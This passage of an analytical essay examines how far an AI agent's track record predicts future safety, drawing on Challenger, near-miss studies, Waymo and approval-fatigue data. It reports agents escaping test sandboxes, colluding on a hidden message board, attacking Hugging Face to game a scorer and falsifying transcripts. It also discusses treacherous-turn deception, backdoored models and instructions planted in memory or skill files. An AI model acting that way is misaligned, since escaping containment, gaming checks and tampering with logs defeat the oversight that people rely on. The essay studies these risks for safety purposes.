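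Feynman found a similar decline in standards for the main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to have each run for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. Feynman pointed out that using the longest-running engines, the obvious choice, would ignore any that had failed early, which is another case of survivorship bias. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

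The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Those at the company that built the main engines put the chance of an engine causing a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000. The engines had had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about 1 per 500 uses of an engine, not counting the faults NASA already knew about.

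The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011. NASA lost a second orbiter, Columbia, in February 2003. It broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Two losses in 135 flights is 1 in 68, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. If the managers' rate had been correct, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

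Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA's safety analysts used what they had learned since to recalculate the risk of past flights, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If they were right, even the engineers who said 1 in 100 in 1986 had been much too optimistic, and NASA had only about an 8% chance of getting through the first 24 flights safely. Analysts who already know how a system failed may overestimate how likely it was to fail, but a risk of 1 in 10 is compatible with the record, since it would produce no more than one loss in the first 25 flights about 27% of the time.

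### Experiments on near misses

Before the loss of Columbia, foam had regularly struck Shuttles during launch. According to *Management Insights* (2008), a set of research summaries in the journal *Management Science*, NASA's engineers and managers seem to have become less worried about the strikes with each successful mission. The researchers wanted to know whether near misses have this effect on people in general.

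Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. All participants read about the same decisions, but some were told that these had ended in success, others in a near miss, and others in failure. The manager got similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure. Participants also thought the manager deserved promotion more after a near miss than after a failure.

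In a second set of studies, people chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier one because the situation felt less dangerous. But Dillon and Tinsley found that these people hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If the same is true of engineers who supervise an agent, asking them how likely it is to fail may not reveal that they have become less careful.

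Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin that found the same effect with floods and hurricanes. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

It is sometimes reasonable to treat a near miss as a sign of strength. If a flood wall holds through three floods, the people behind it have some evidence that it works. According to an article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, some researchers call a near miss "resilient" if people conclude from it that the system is strong, and "vulnerable" if they conclude that it is weak. These labels describe people's interpretations, which may be wrong. To check an interpretation, it helps to ask what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. If an agent tries to delete the live database and a permission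 check blocks it, the firm has evidence that the agent is unreliable and that the check works. If the only thing that prevented harm was that the database happened to be empty that day, the firm has evidence only that the agent is unreliable.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a firm can lose by recording a near miss as a success. Under the two hypotheses from earlier, a flawed agent fails seriously once in 1,000 tasks and a sound one once in 100,000. If half of either agent's dangerous mistakes do no harm by luck, near misses are as frequent as serious failures for each. The firm initially gives each hypothesis a 50% probability, and its agent then completes 2,000 tasks with one near miss and no serious failures.

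| How the firm treats the near miss | Probability that the agent is flawed | Expected serious failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary success | 12% | 1.3 |
| As a near miss | 66% | 6.6 |

One near miss outweighs the evidence from all the other tasks in the log, because a reliable agent would have had only about a 2% chance of producing one.

People can also read too much into near misses. Tinsley wrote in 2023 that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, and that organisations often fail to learn from them. But investigators look for early warnings after a disaster, and nobody searches as hard through the history of a system that never failed. Even if most disasters follow near misses, most near misses may not lead to disasters. To judge how alarming a particular kind of near miss is, investigators would also have to count the times no disaster followed.

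### Disasters that would leave no observers

Survivorship has an extreme form in which the people examining the record are themselves the survivors. Nobody could find evidence of a past event that wiped out life on Earth, because nobody would be here to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of such events. ("Anthropic" here means "to do with human observers" and has no connection with the AI company.)

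Their argument fits in one formula. Let *P* be the chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period and *Q* the chance that life survives one. There are three possible outcomes: no eruption, with probability 1 − *P*; an eruption that life survives, with probability *PQ*; and a fatal eruption. Observers exist afterwards only in the first two cases, so the chance that they find an eruption in their past is:

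*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this is 9%, and the true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general the ratio is (1 − *P* + *PQ*) ÷ *Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues call the set of histories that nobody could observe the *anthropic shadow*.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors will tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate implies. But life's long survival is also evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, since it would be unlikely if they were common. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

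The cancellation is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a geologist finds two eruptions in 100 periods and knows that life has only a 10% chance of surviving each one. The geologist compares a true rate of 2% with one of 20%:

| | If the true rate is 2% | If the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives 100 periods | 16% | about 2 in a billion |
| Chance of two eruptions, given that life survived | 1.7% | 26% |
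| Chance of both | 0.27% | less than 1 in a billion |

The second row alone favours 20%, as the anthropic shadow argument suggests, but multiplying the rows favours 2%, the observed frequency, by about four million to one.

The algebra gives the same result for any record. The probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of which life survives, is proportional to:

*P*ᵏ × (1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ

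The last factor is the same for every value of *P*, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rest is the formula for tossing a coin, which is highest when *P* equals *k*/*n*. Thomas illustrates this with a man who tosses a coin to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but happens to stay silent during these tosses. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

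Researchers disagree about whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. In a 2005 paper that Thomas quotes, Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued that they may not, because observers will always find that their own planet has been lucky. Thomas replies that what matters is the evidence people have, and that it isn't important in itself that they couldn't have had different evidence. In one of his examples, a man seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns little about the diet because he would have found ten centenarians anyway. He would have learned a lot if he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100.

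The same difference separates a supplier who shows off an agent with a spotless record from a customer who picked an agent at the start. Thomas claims that humanity's position resembles the customer's in the way that matters. To support this, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's volcanoes and would exist whatever happened on Earth, and argues that the Martian and the Earthling should reach the same estimate.

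An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine. Its author admits there is a high chance of having missed something, because so many clever people accept the original argument. The argument from cancellation seems sound, but it depends on treating survival as ordinary evidence, and the arithmetic will not persuade people who reject that step on philosophical grounds.

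### Has the absence of catastrophe discredited AI warnings?

Some critics argue that warnings about catastrophic AI have lost credibility because developers keep releasing more powerful systems and no catastrophe has followed. Thomas's analysis implies that the absence of extinction is evidence against the warnings, even though nobody could have survived to observe extinction. How strong that evidence is depends on what the warnings predicted.

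Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to an alarming view of AI and 50% to a view on which catastrophe is impossible. If the alarming view implied a 90% chance that the systems released so far would cause a catastrophe, the lack of one should lower that view's probability to 9%. If it implied only a 2% chance, because the danger would come from much more capable systems, its probability should fall only to 49.5%. The record is therefore strong evidence against predictions that a particular model now in use would cause disaster, but very weak evidence against warnings about later models.

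The record is also short. If each of the four years since ChatGPT's release counts as an independent trial, the absence of a catastrophe rules out only an annual risk above 53% at the customary 5% significance level.

Critics can fairly object that a warning which always applies to the next system can never be proved wrong. Those who issue such warnings can answer by naming signs that should appear before a catastrophe, and by when. The 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by October 2026 may be such signs. They resemble eroded seals more than successful flights, because the agents did things their developer had not intended. But a breached website is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the two sides disagree about whether the same causes could produce both.

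Precautions also make a track record harder to interpret, just as review does with an agent's log. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. When little went wrong on 1 January, many people concluded that the warnings had been exaggerated. They may have been partly right, since some countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. For AI, nobody has a comparison group of similar systems released without safeguards.

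Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue against waiting for evidence of harm before regulating. They point out that many engineering disasters happened to systems that had worked normally for a long time, and that Challenger had launched successfully nine times before the disaster. These cases show how little a clean record can prove, but they don't show that disaster is likely, because examples chosen from disasters leave out all the systems that worked normally for a long time and kept working.

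The people they criticise mostly make a different argument from the one about lost credibility. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimating the probability of disaster from highly general AI because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. If they are right, nobody can use the years without a disaster to calibrate a low estimate either.

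A third group, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argue that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. One can hold this view without thinking the risk is small. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first regulate how AI is developed, for instance by requiring documentation, so that evidence becomes available. Bommasani and colleagues also favour incident reporting and monitoring, but don't say what regulators should do about either. The two groups therefore agree more about gathering evidence than about whether to restrict what developers may build before that evidence exists.

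## When past behaviour stops predicting future behaviour

A firm's records can mislead it even if they include every failure, near misses and withdrawn agents. An accurate record describes a particular system doing particular work, so it stops applying if either changes. It may also stop applying when more is at stake, because a system's reasons for behaving well on small matters may not hold for large ones.

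### Changes to a deployed agent

An agent consists of a model plus the instructions, tools and text files it uses while it works. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes skill files, which explain how to do particular jobs; memory files, which carry information between sessions; and configuration files, which set out the agent's values and limits. Both people and the agents themselves edit these files. If someone adds a line to a skill file telling the agent to fetch administrator passwords, the agent will fetch them unless something stops it, even though the model hasn't changed. In March 2026, Cisco researchers showed that malicious instructions planted in Claude Code's memory file could change its behaviour across sessions and projects.

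Giving an agent a new tool can make its track record obsolete, even if it still makes decisions the same way, because it had no chance to misuse that tool in its earlier tasks.

Leshin and colleagues conclude that somebody must re-evaluate an agent as its files change. But most edits are harmless, and a firm that treated every edit as the start of a new agent would never have much of a track record, so it needs to know which edits to worry about. Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skill files and wrote altered versions that made an agent more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. They trained a simple statistical model to score the difference between the old text and the new. The model identified the direction of the change in 91.2% of 68 pairs, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules. GPT-5.4, when simply prompted to identify the direction, got all 68 right.

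These were easy cases, because the researchers wrote the edits to make a clear difference. The scores also measure the files, not what an agent does after reading them. A firm could use such a method to choose which edits to test, but it would still have to test them.

### An update with mixed results

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1, for five months in production. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. They used a checklist covering nine areas, such as conversation structure, response delays and audio quality. They also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or audio badly out of sync with the video.

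On 12 April, micro1 released an update that switched Zara to a new voice model, rewrote part of its speech software and changed much of its prompt. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before the update with the two after it. The share of interviews with a critical failure rose by 4.7 percentage points, which is roughly 1,500 more such interviews a week even at the study's lowest weekly volume of about 32,000. But the score for conversation structure also rose, by 0.37 standard deviations, and the overall checklist score by 0.20, so a firm that looked only at the checklist score would have thought the update a success.

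The comparison doesn't prove that the update caused the rise. Anything else that happened in a fortnight could have affected every interview in that batch, so the comparison is effectively between four batches rather than hundreds of independent recordings. The rise in the overall checklist score has a p-value of 0.008 if the recordings are treated as independent, but 0.29 if the calculation accounts for the batches.

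Other explanations are possible. When a candidate reconnected during an interview, a fault in the recording system could overwrite the first part of the recording, and a reviewer might have blamed Zara. Nobody knows when that fault began. The candidates were also changing, as the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

Zhang and Esposito checked for a change around 23 April, when none should have occurred. The company that supplies the voice model launched a new version that day, but micro1 did not adopt it. The checklist score moved by only 0.02 standard deviations around that date, so the larger movement around 12 April probably wasn't just the usual variation between batches. The same check can't settle the question about critical failures, because two of the four batches around 23 April are also part of the comparison for 12 April.

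The rate of critical failures peaked at 6.3% in early May and had fallen to about 2.5% by August. Reliability can therefore get worse and recover within one record, and an average over the five months would hide both changes.

### Changes in how people measure

The reviewers changed as well. One reviewer scored every recording until 21 May, when a second joined. The second reviewer's checklist scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's for the same batches. The unadjusted scores were flat from March to August, but Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations after correcting for the reviewer. A single correction for strictness wouldn't have been enough, because the second reviewer was harsher on the checklist but less likely to flag a critical failure. Zhang and Esposito could separate differences between the reviewers from changes in the agent only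 because both reviewers had scored the same batches. A firm that uses an AI model as its grader has the same problem whenever that model changes.

A checklist can also miss a change. On a test version of Zara that never reached candidates, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 in a few weeks, but the checklist scores barely moved because the list didn't cover what the reviewer disliked.

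### How quickly a record goes stale

The largest jump in Zara's checklist score came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent update, and nothing in micro1's change log explains it. Somebody may have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier may have changed the model without renaming it, or the mix of candidates may have shifted again. A firm therefore can't assume that its system's track record is still valid just because it hasn't released an update.

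Zhang and Esposito estimate how long an evaluation stays useful by treating reliability as something that drifts at random. If *P* is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, and drift adds *q* to it every week, then after *h* weeks:

uncertainty = √(*P* + *qh*)

For Zara's checklist score, *q* was about 0.0074 and *P* about 0.003. Five weeks after the last evaluation, the uncertainty is therefore √(0.003 + 0.037), or 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the change around the April update. From that point, micro1 could not have told from that evaluation whether another change of that size had happened.

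Five weeks is a very rough figure. The 95% confidence interval for the drift rate implies a range of one to 21 weeks, and most of the estimated drift comes from the unexplained jump in May. Without that jump, the checklist score does not detectably drift between updates. Applying the figure to another agent would be a mistake, but the method needs only repeated evaluations, so the hypothetical firm could calculate its own.

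### Waymo's freeway suspension

Even an unchanged system can become less reliable when people use it somewhere new. Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers is one of the strongest for any AI system, but the comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive there.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of the cars entered construction zones. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that a restriction and corrective steps followed.

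On 5 November, three Waymos again entered an active construction closure, this time on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, though they kept running on city streets. The order became public six days later. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series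 Of Incidents*, this was the second time that year that freeway rides had been halted in California.

The ban is consistent with the injury record, which counts only crashes that hurt someone. The regulator was responding to near misses on Route 101. Nobody was hurt in them, so they would not have added to the count even if the comparison had covered freeways.

A flaw that rarely causes mistakes on one kind of road can cause many on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car wrongly enters one in 50 closures of a certain kind, and that it meets such a closure once in 5 million miles on city streets but once in 50,000 miles on freeways. Over 250 million miles, it would make about one such mistake on city streets and about 100 on freeways.

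The news reports give neither Waymo's freeway mileage nor the rate at which human drivers enter closures, so we can't tell from them how dangerous its freeway driving was overall, or whether it was worse than people's. The three cars on Route 101 also weren't three independent failures, because they shared the same software and met the same closure. The recurrence is stronger evidence, and the department could reasonably conclude from it that the corrective steps after May had not solved the problem and that it should wait for proof before trusting another fix.

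### Sobel's hostile adviser

Firms can look for a new software version or a new kind of road. It is harder to prepare for an unchanged system that behaves differently on familiar work because it has more to gain.

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this problem in people. A decision-maker relies on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who wants the same outcomes, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round the adviser learns a fact that the decision-maker needs and reports it truthfully or falsely. The decision-maker acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. Some rounds matter more than others.

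The friend tells the truth. The enemy would like to lie, but a lie works only if the decision-maker believes it, and once caught, the enemy loses all influence. So the enemy compares two quantities:

lie now if: gain from a successful lie today > value of being trusted in later rounds

The enemy gives good advice on small matters because it would gain too little from giving bad advice. When a large enough matter comes up, it does better to "cash in" on the reputation it has built by giving bad advice. This strategy can work even if enemies are rare. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) had already shown that a small amount of uncertainty about a player's motives can be enough to make building a reputation worthwhile.

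Bayes' rule shows why the good advice gives no protection. Suppose the hypothetical firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its coding agent is hostile in Sobel's sense, and that hostile and friendly agents behave identically on low-stakes tasks. If either type would produce the firm's record with probability *L*, then:

P(hostile | record) = 0.1 × *L* ÷ (0.1 × *L* + 0.9 × *L*) = 10%

The two likelihoods are equal, so *L* cancels out. The number of tasks affects only *L*, so the firm should be exactly as suspicious after ten million successes as it was before the first.

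Good conduct is informative only when a hostile agent might have behaved differently. If a hostile agent would misbehave half the time on a medium-sized task, seeing an agent behave well on it once would lower the estimated probability that the agent is hostile from 10% to 5.3%. But the firm has to risk a medium-sized loss to get this evidence.

### The treacherous turn

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom criticises the idea that developers could keep a powerful new AI system confined, watch how it behaves, and release it if it seems cooperative. A system whose goals conflicted with its developers' would also have a reason to cooperate while confined, since they could otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It would lose that reason once it was strong enough that nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a *treacherous turn*.

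An improving track record wouldn't show that an AI system is reliable. Bostrom imagines a world in which AI systems have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people learn to associate intelligence with safety. But a more intelligent hostile system would also make fewer mistakes that revealed its hostility, so the observed failure rate could fall while the danger grew.

Bostrom also describes a case that involves no deception. A system built to make its sponsor happy might do so in ordinary, welcome ways until it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its goal hasn't changed, but it has found a new way to achieve it. Its early behaviour is therefore useless for predicting what it would do with greater abilities.

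The deceptive version needs more assumptions. The system must have goals that extend beyond its current task, understand that people would correct it if they knew about them, recognise when it can safely stop cooperating, and be skilled enough not to give itself away before then. If any of these assumptions is false, hostile and friendly systems will behave differently somewhere in the record, and the likelihood ratio will no longer be 1.

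### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented recent case of serious misconduct by AI agents only partly fits Bostrom's description. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company was running with reduced safeguards and never intended to release.

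OpenAI let investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could trick the scorer into passing them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

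The agents attacked to get a passing score, not to betray trust they had spent months earning, so this was not a treacherous turn in the deceptive sense. Many didn't need the attack, because they already had an answer that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

A change in the agents' situation explains more of their behaviour. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. According to OpenAI, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Even a long record of good conduct on solvable tasks would have been a poor guide to how these agents behaved when stuck.

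Contact with other agents mattered too. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part in the message board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. A developer that had tested agents one at a time would have had little evidence of how they would behave together, and one that multiplied their individual failure rates would have badly underestimated the chance of hundreds failing at once.

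The investigation focused on one week in July. Its agreed scope did not cover two of the most relevant questions: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Does training make conduct consistent?

Sobel's adviser has fixed motives from the start, whereas training shapes an AI model's motives and behaviour together. One reply to Bostrom relies on this difference. Training covers a very large number of situations, and "be honest" is a simpler rule to learn than "be honest until a lie would bring enough benefit". If training favours simple rules that work everywhere, a model that is honest on small matters is probably honest on large ones for the same reasons.

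Both rules produce the same behaviour in situations where lying wouldn't benefit the model. If training contains only such situations, it doesn't directly favour either rule, and which one the model learns depends on how strongly training favours simplicity, which is still disputed.

Training can also make bad conduct consistent. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also communicated with each other without authorisation more often. In July, the agents behaved in similar ways on a much larger scale.

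This gives the reply some support, since misconduct in training did foreshadow the serious misconduct that followed. But OpenAI measured these trends only afterwards, using monitoring it had improved with hindsight, so consistent conduct did not help it predict the attack.

### Slips and traces

Another reply is that no system would become a perfect deceiver overnight. Less capable systems would try first and make mistakes, and people would notice. The strength of this reply depends on how often a hostile agent would slip. The table assumes that the firm starts with a 10% suspicion and that a friendly agent never makes a slip of this kind:

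| How often a hostile agent slips and somebody notices | Suspicion after 2,000 tasks without a slip |
|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 8.3% |
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 1.5% |
| Once in 100 tasks | almost 0% |

Deceivers who are even slightly careless would therefore be fairly easy to rule out, but very careful ones would not.

So far, AI systems have been careless about hiding misconduct. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how simple methods of monitoring models' written reasoning caught them cheating on METR's evaluations. The models were aware that users would not want them to cheat and did it anyway. A year later, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were just as open in their reasoning, and they left more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. If current models were waiting for a chance to betray people, it is hard to see why they would write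 so freely about misconduct for the sake of a test score.

Traces are useful only if somebody reads them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The agents had begun leaving messages for one another on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. But the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise that the agents were using a message board or why it mattered. OpenAI uncovered the attack only after an alert on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began in earnest. In terms of the table, the agents slipped constantly, but for two months the right people noticed almost none of the slips.

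The agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The entries it found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. Because some agents have already tried to alter the logs that investigators would rely on, a developer can't count on future lapses remaining in those logs.

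In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If it is the last, that may be because developers fixed the problem or because later models became better at hiding it.

### Evidence from inside the model

Developers might be able to tell the two apart by examining a model's internal activity. A model that recognises a test can pass it by behaving well, but it may not be able to disguise what happens inside it. Leshin and colleagues draw on 2023 work by Zou and others, who found patterns in language models' internal activity that correspond to properties such as honesty. Researchers can use these patterns to monitor those properties. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal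 activity predicted with very high accuracy when they were about to misbehave.

Even an imperfect check of this kind could lower the probability that a model is hostile, which no number of successes on small tasks would do. Suppose the check flags 80% of hostile models and wrongly flags 5% of friendly ones. If a model passes, the probability that it is hostile falls from 10% to 2.3%.

But those error rates are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure. To find out how many hostile models a check misses, researchers need models they know are hostile. They can train such models, as Anthropic did, but a model that developed hostile goals without anyone intending it might look different inside. The classifier also recognised misbehaviour when the cue was present, so it would be more useful as an alarm during a high-stakes task than as proof beforehand that a model is safe to use.

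The Hugging Face incident can't show whether such a check would have worked. OpenAI locked away the main model's weights after the attack and METR could not run the model, so METR based its conclusions about the agents' motives on what the agents did and wrote.

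## Deciding how much autonomy to grant an agent

People seldom calculate anything before they give an agent more autonomy. They approve its actions one at a time, nothing goes badly wrong, and eventually they stop checking. A firm can instead decide in advance what the agent may do at each stage and what track record it needs to reach the next.

### Why experienced users approve more

Users with 750 sessions of Claude Code run it on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users do, and they also interrupt it more. Anthropic suggests that these experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

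Some of this may reflect users learning to judge the agent better. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users who noticed this improvement had good reason to trust the agent more. But interruptions could rise with experience even if nobody's judgement improved. Users who approve each action before it runs rarely need to interrupt, and experienced users may take on harder tasks.

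Habit could produce the same pattern. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so people who found the requests tiresome had to change a setting, and more of them would have changed it by their 750th session than by their tenth. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

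The experienced users may also be a different mix of people from the new users. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new users are eager and run 45% of their sessions on automatic approval, while the other 70 are cautious and run 10% of theirs that way. The average is 20.5%. If all the eager users stay and 65 of the cautious ones stop using the agent, the average among those left is 40%, although nobody has changed how often they use automatic approval.

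It is unlikely that so many users left, but departures don't have to explain the whole rise. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged at least five a day, which is not typical of new users. Anthropic could separate the explanations by following the same users from their first session. Its published averages are better evidence of what heavy users do than of whether experience teaches people when to trust an agent.

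### What an approval is worth

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate is alarming only if users also accept the dangerous ones.

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid professional testers, one request partway through a coding session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

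When people approve most dangerous requests, their approval is weak evidence that an action is safe. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 requests are dangerous, and that people approve 97% of the harmless ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, 8.9 in 10,000 approved actions are still dangerous. If a tired user catches only 5% of the dangerous requests, the rate is 9.8 in 10,000.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify making an automatic check, called auto mode, the default way to approve actions for most individual and team accounts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, indifference alone doesn't easily explain the drop within a session, which fits what psychologists have found about other repeated warnings.

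The hypothetical firm's engineers review finished tasks, which is different from answering permission requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that those who reviewed code carefully did not necessarily review permission requests carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they received. Knowing about security incidents didn't seem to help: 70% of developers who knew of one often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues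 adjusted for how much people used agents.

A firm shouldn't count approvals as successes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

Poor review also saves the firm less money. If its engineers caught only 13.6% of serious failures, a $2 review would pay for itself only if the agent failed more than once in about 1,360 tasks. The firm would then have a stronger case for dropping review, although the agent would be no safer.

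### Trust after a failure

In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. Overtrust leads people to misuse a machine, and undertrust leads to disuse. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a well-known case of disuse in experiments published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. They seemed to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

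On that evidence, a few conspicuous failures might make companies too cautious about agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat that could be read as an example. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were working towards doing so within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

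The two samples are only roughly comparable. Each month VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group of its readers and panel members: 140 people in August, about 118 of them at organisations with agents, and 108 in July, according to the consultancy Renascence. If these were random samples, chance would rarely produce a 19-point gap. The August group included proportionally more final purchasing decision-makers. That doesn't explain the fall, because the share among them also dropped, from 88% to 61%, but other differences between the groups might.

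July's share may also have been unusually high. In June it was about two thirds, according to Machine Learning Times, which republished those results. August's share was lower than June's too, but in samples this small the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Companies probably became more cautious over the summer, though by less than the headline suggests, and Plumb says the data don't establish why.

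The July survey also found that companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed customers trusted automated tests less but were moving towards autonomy faster, according to a summary in TheNote's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. The failures may not have caused the faster move, because a company that uses agents for more of its work will have both more failures and more plans for autonomy.

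### Confidence bootstrapping

When a system is too new for anyone to show that it will be safe for its whole life, its owner can limit its use at first and expand it as the record of safe operation grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this *confidence bootstrapping* and work out how fast use can expand. They calculate how likely the system is to get through a definite amount of further use without a mishap, rather than trying to prove a very low failure rate. The *confidence horizon* is the longest stretch of further use for which that probability stays above a chosen level.

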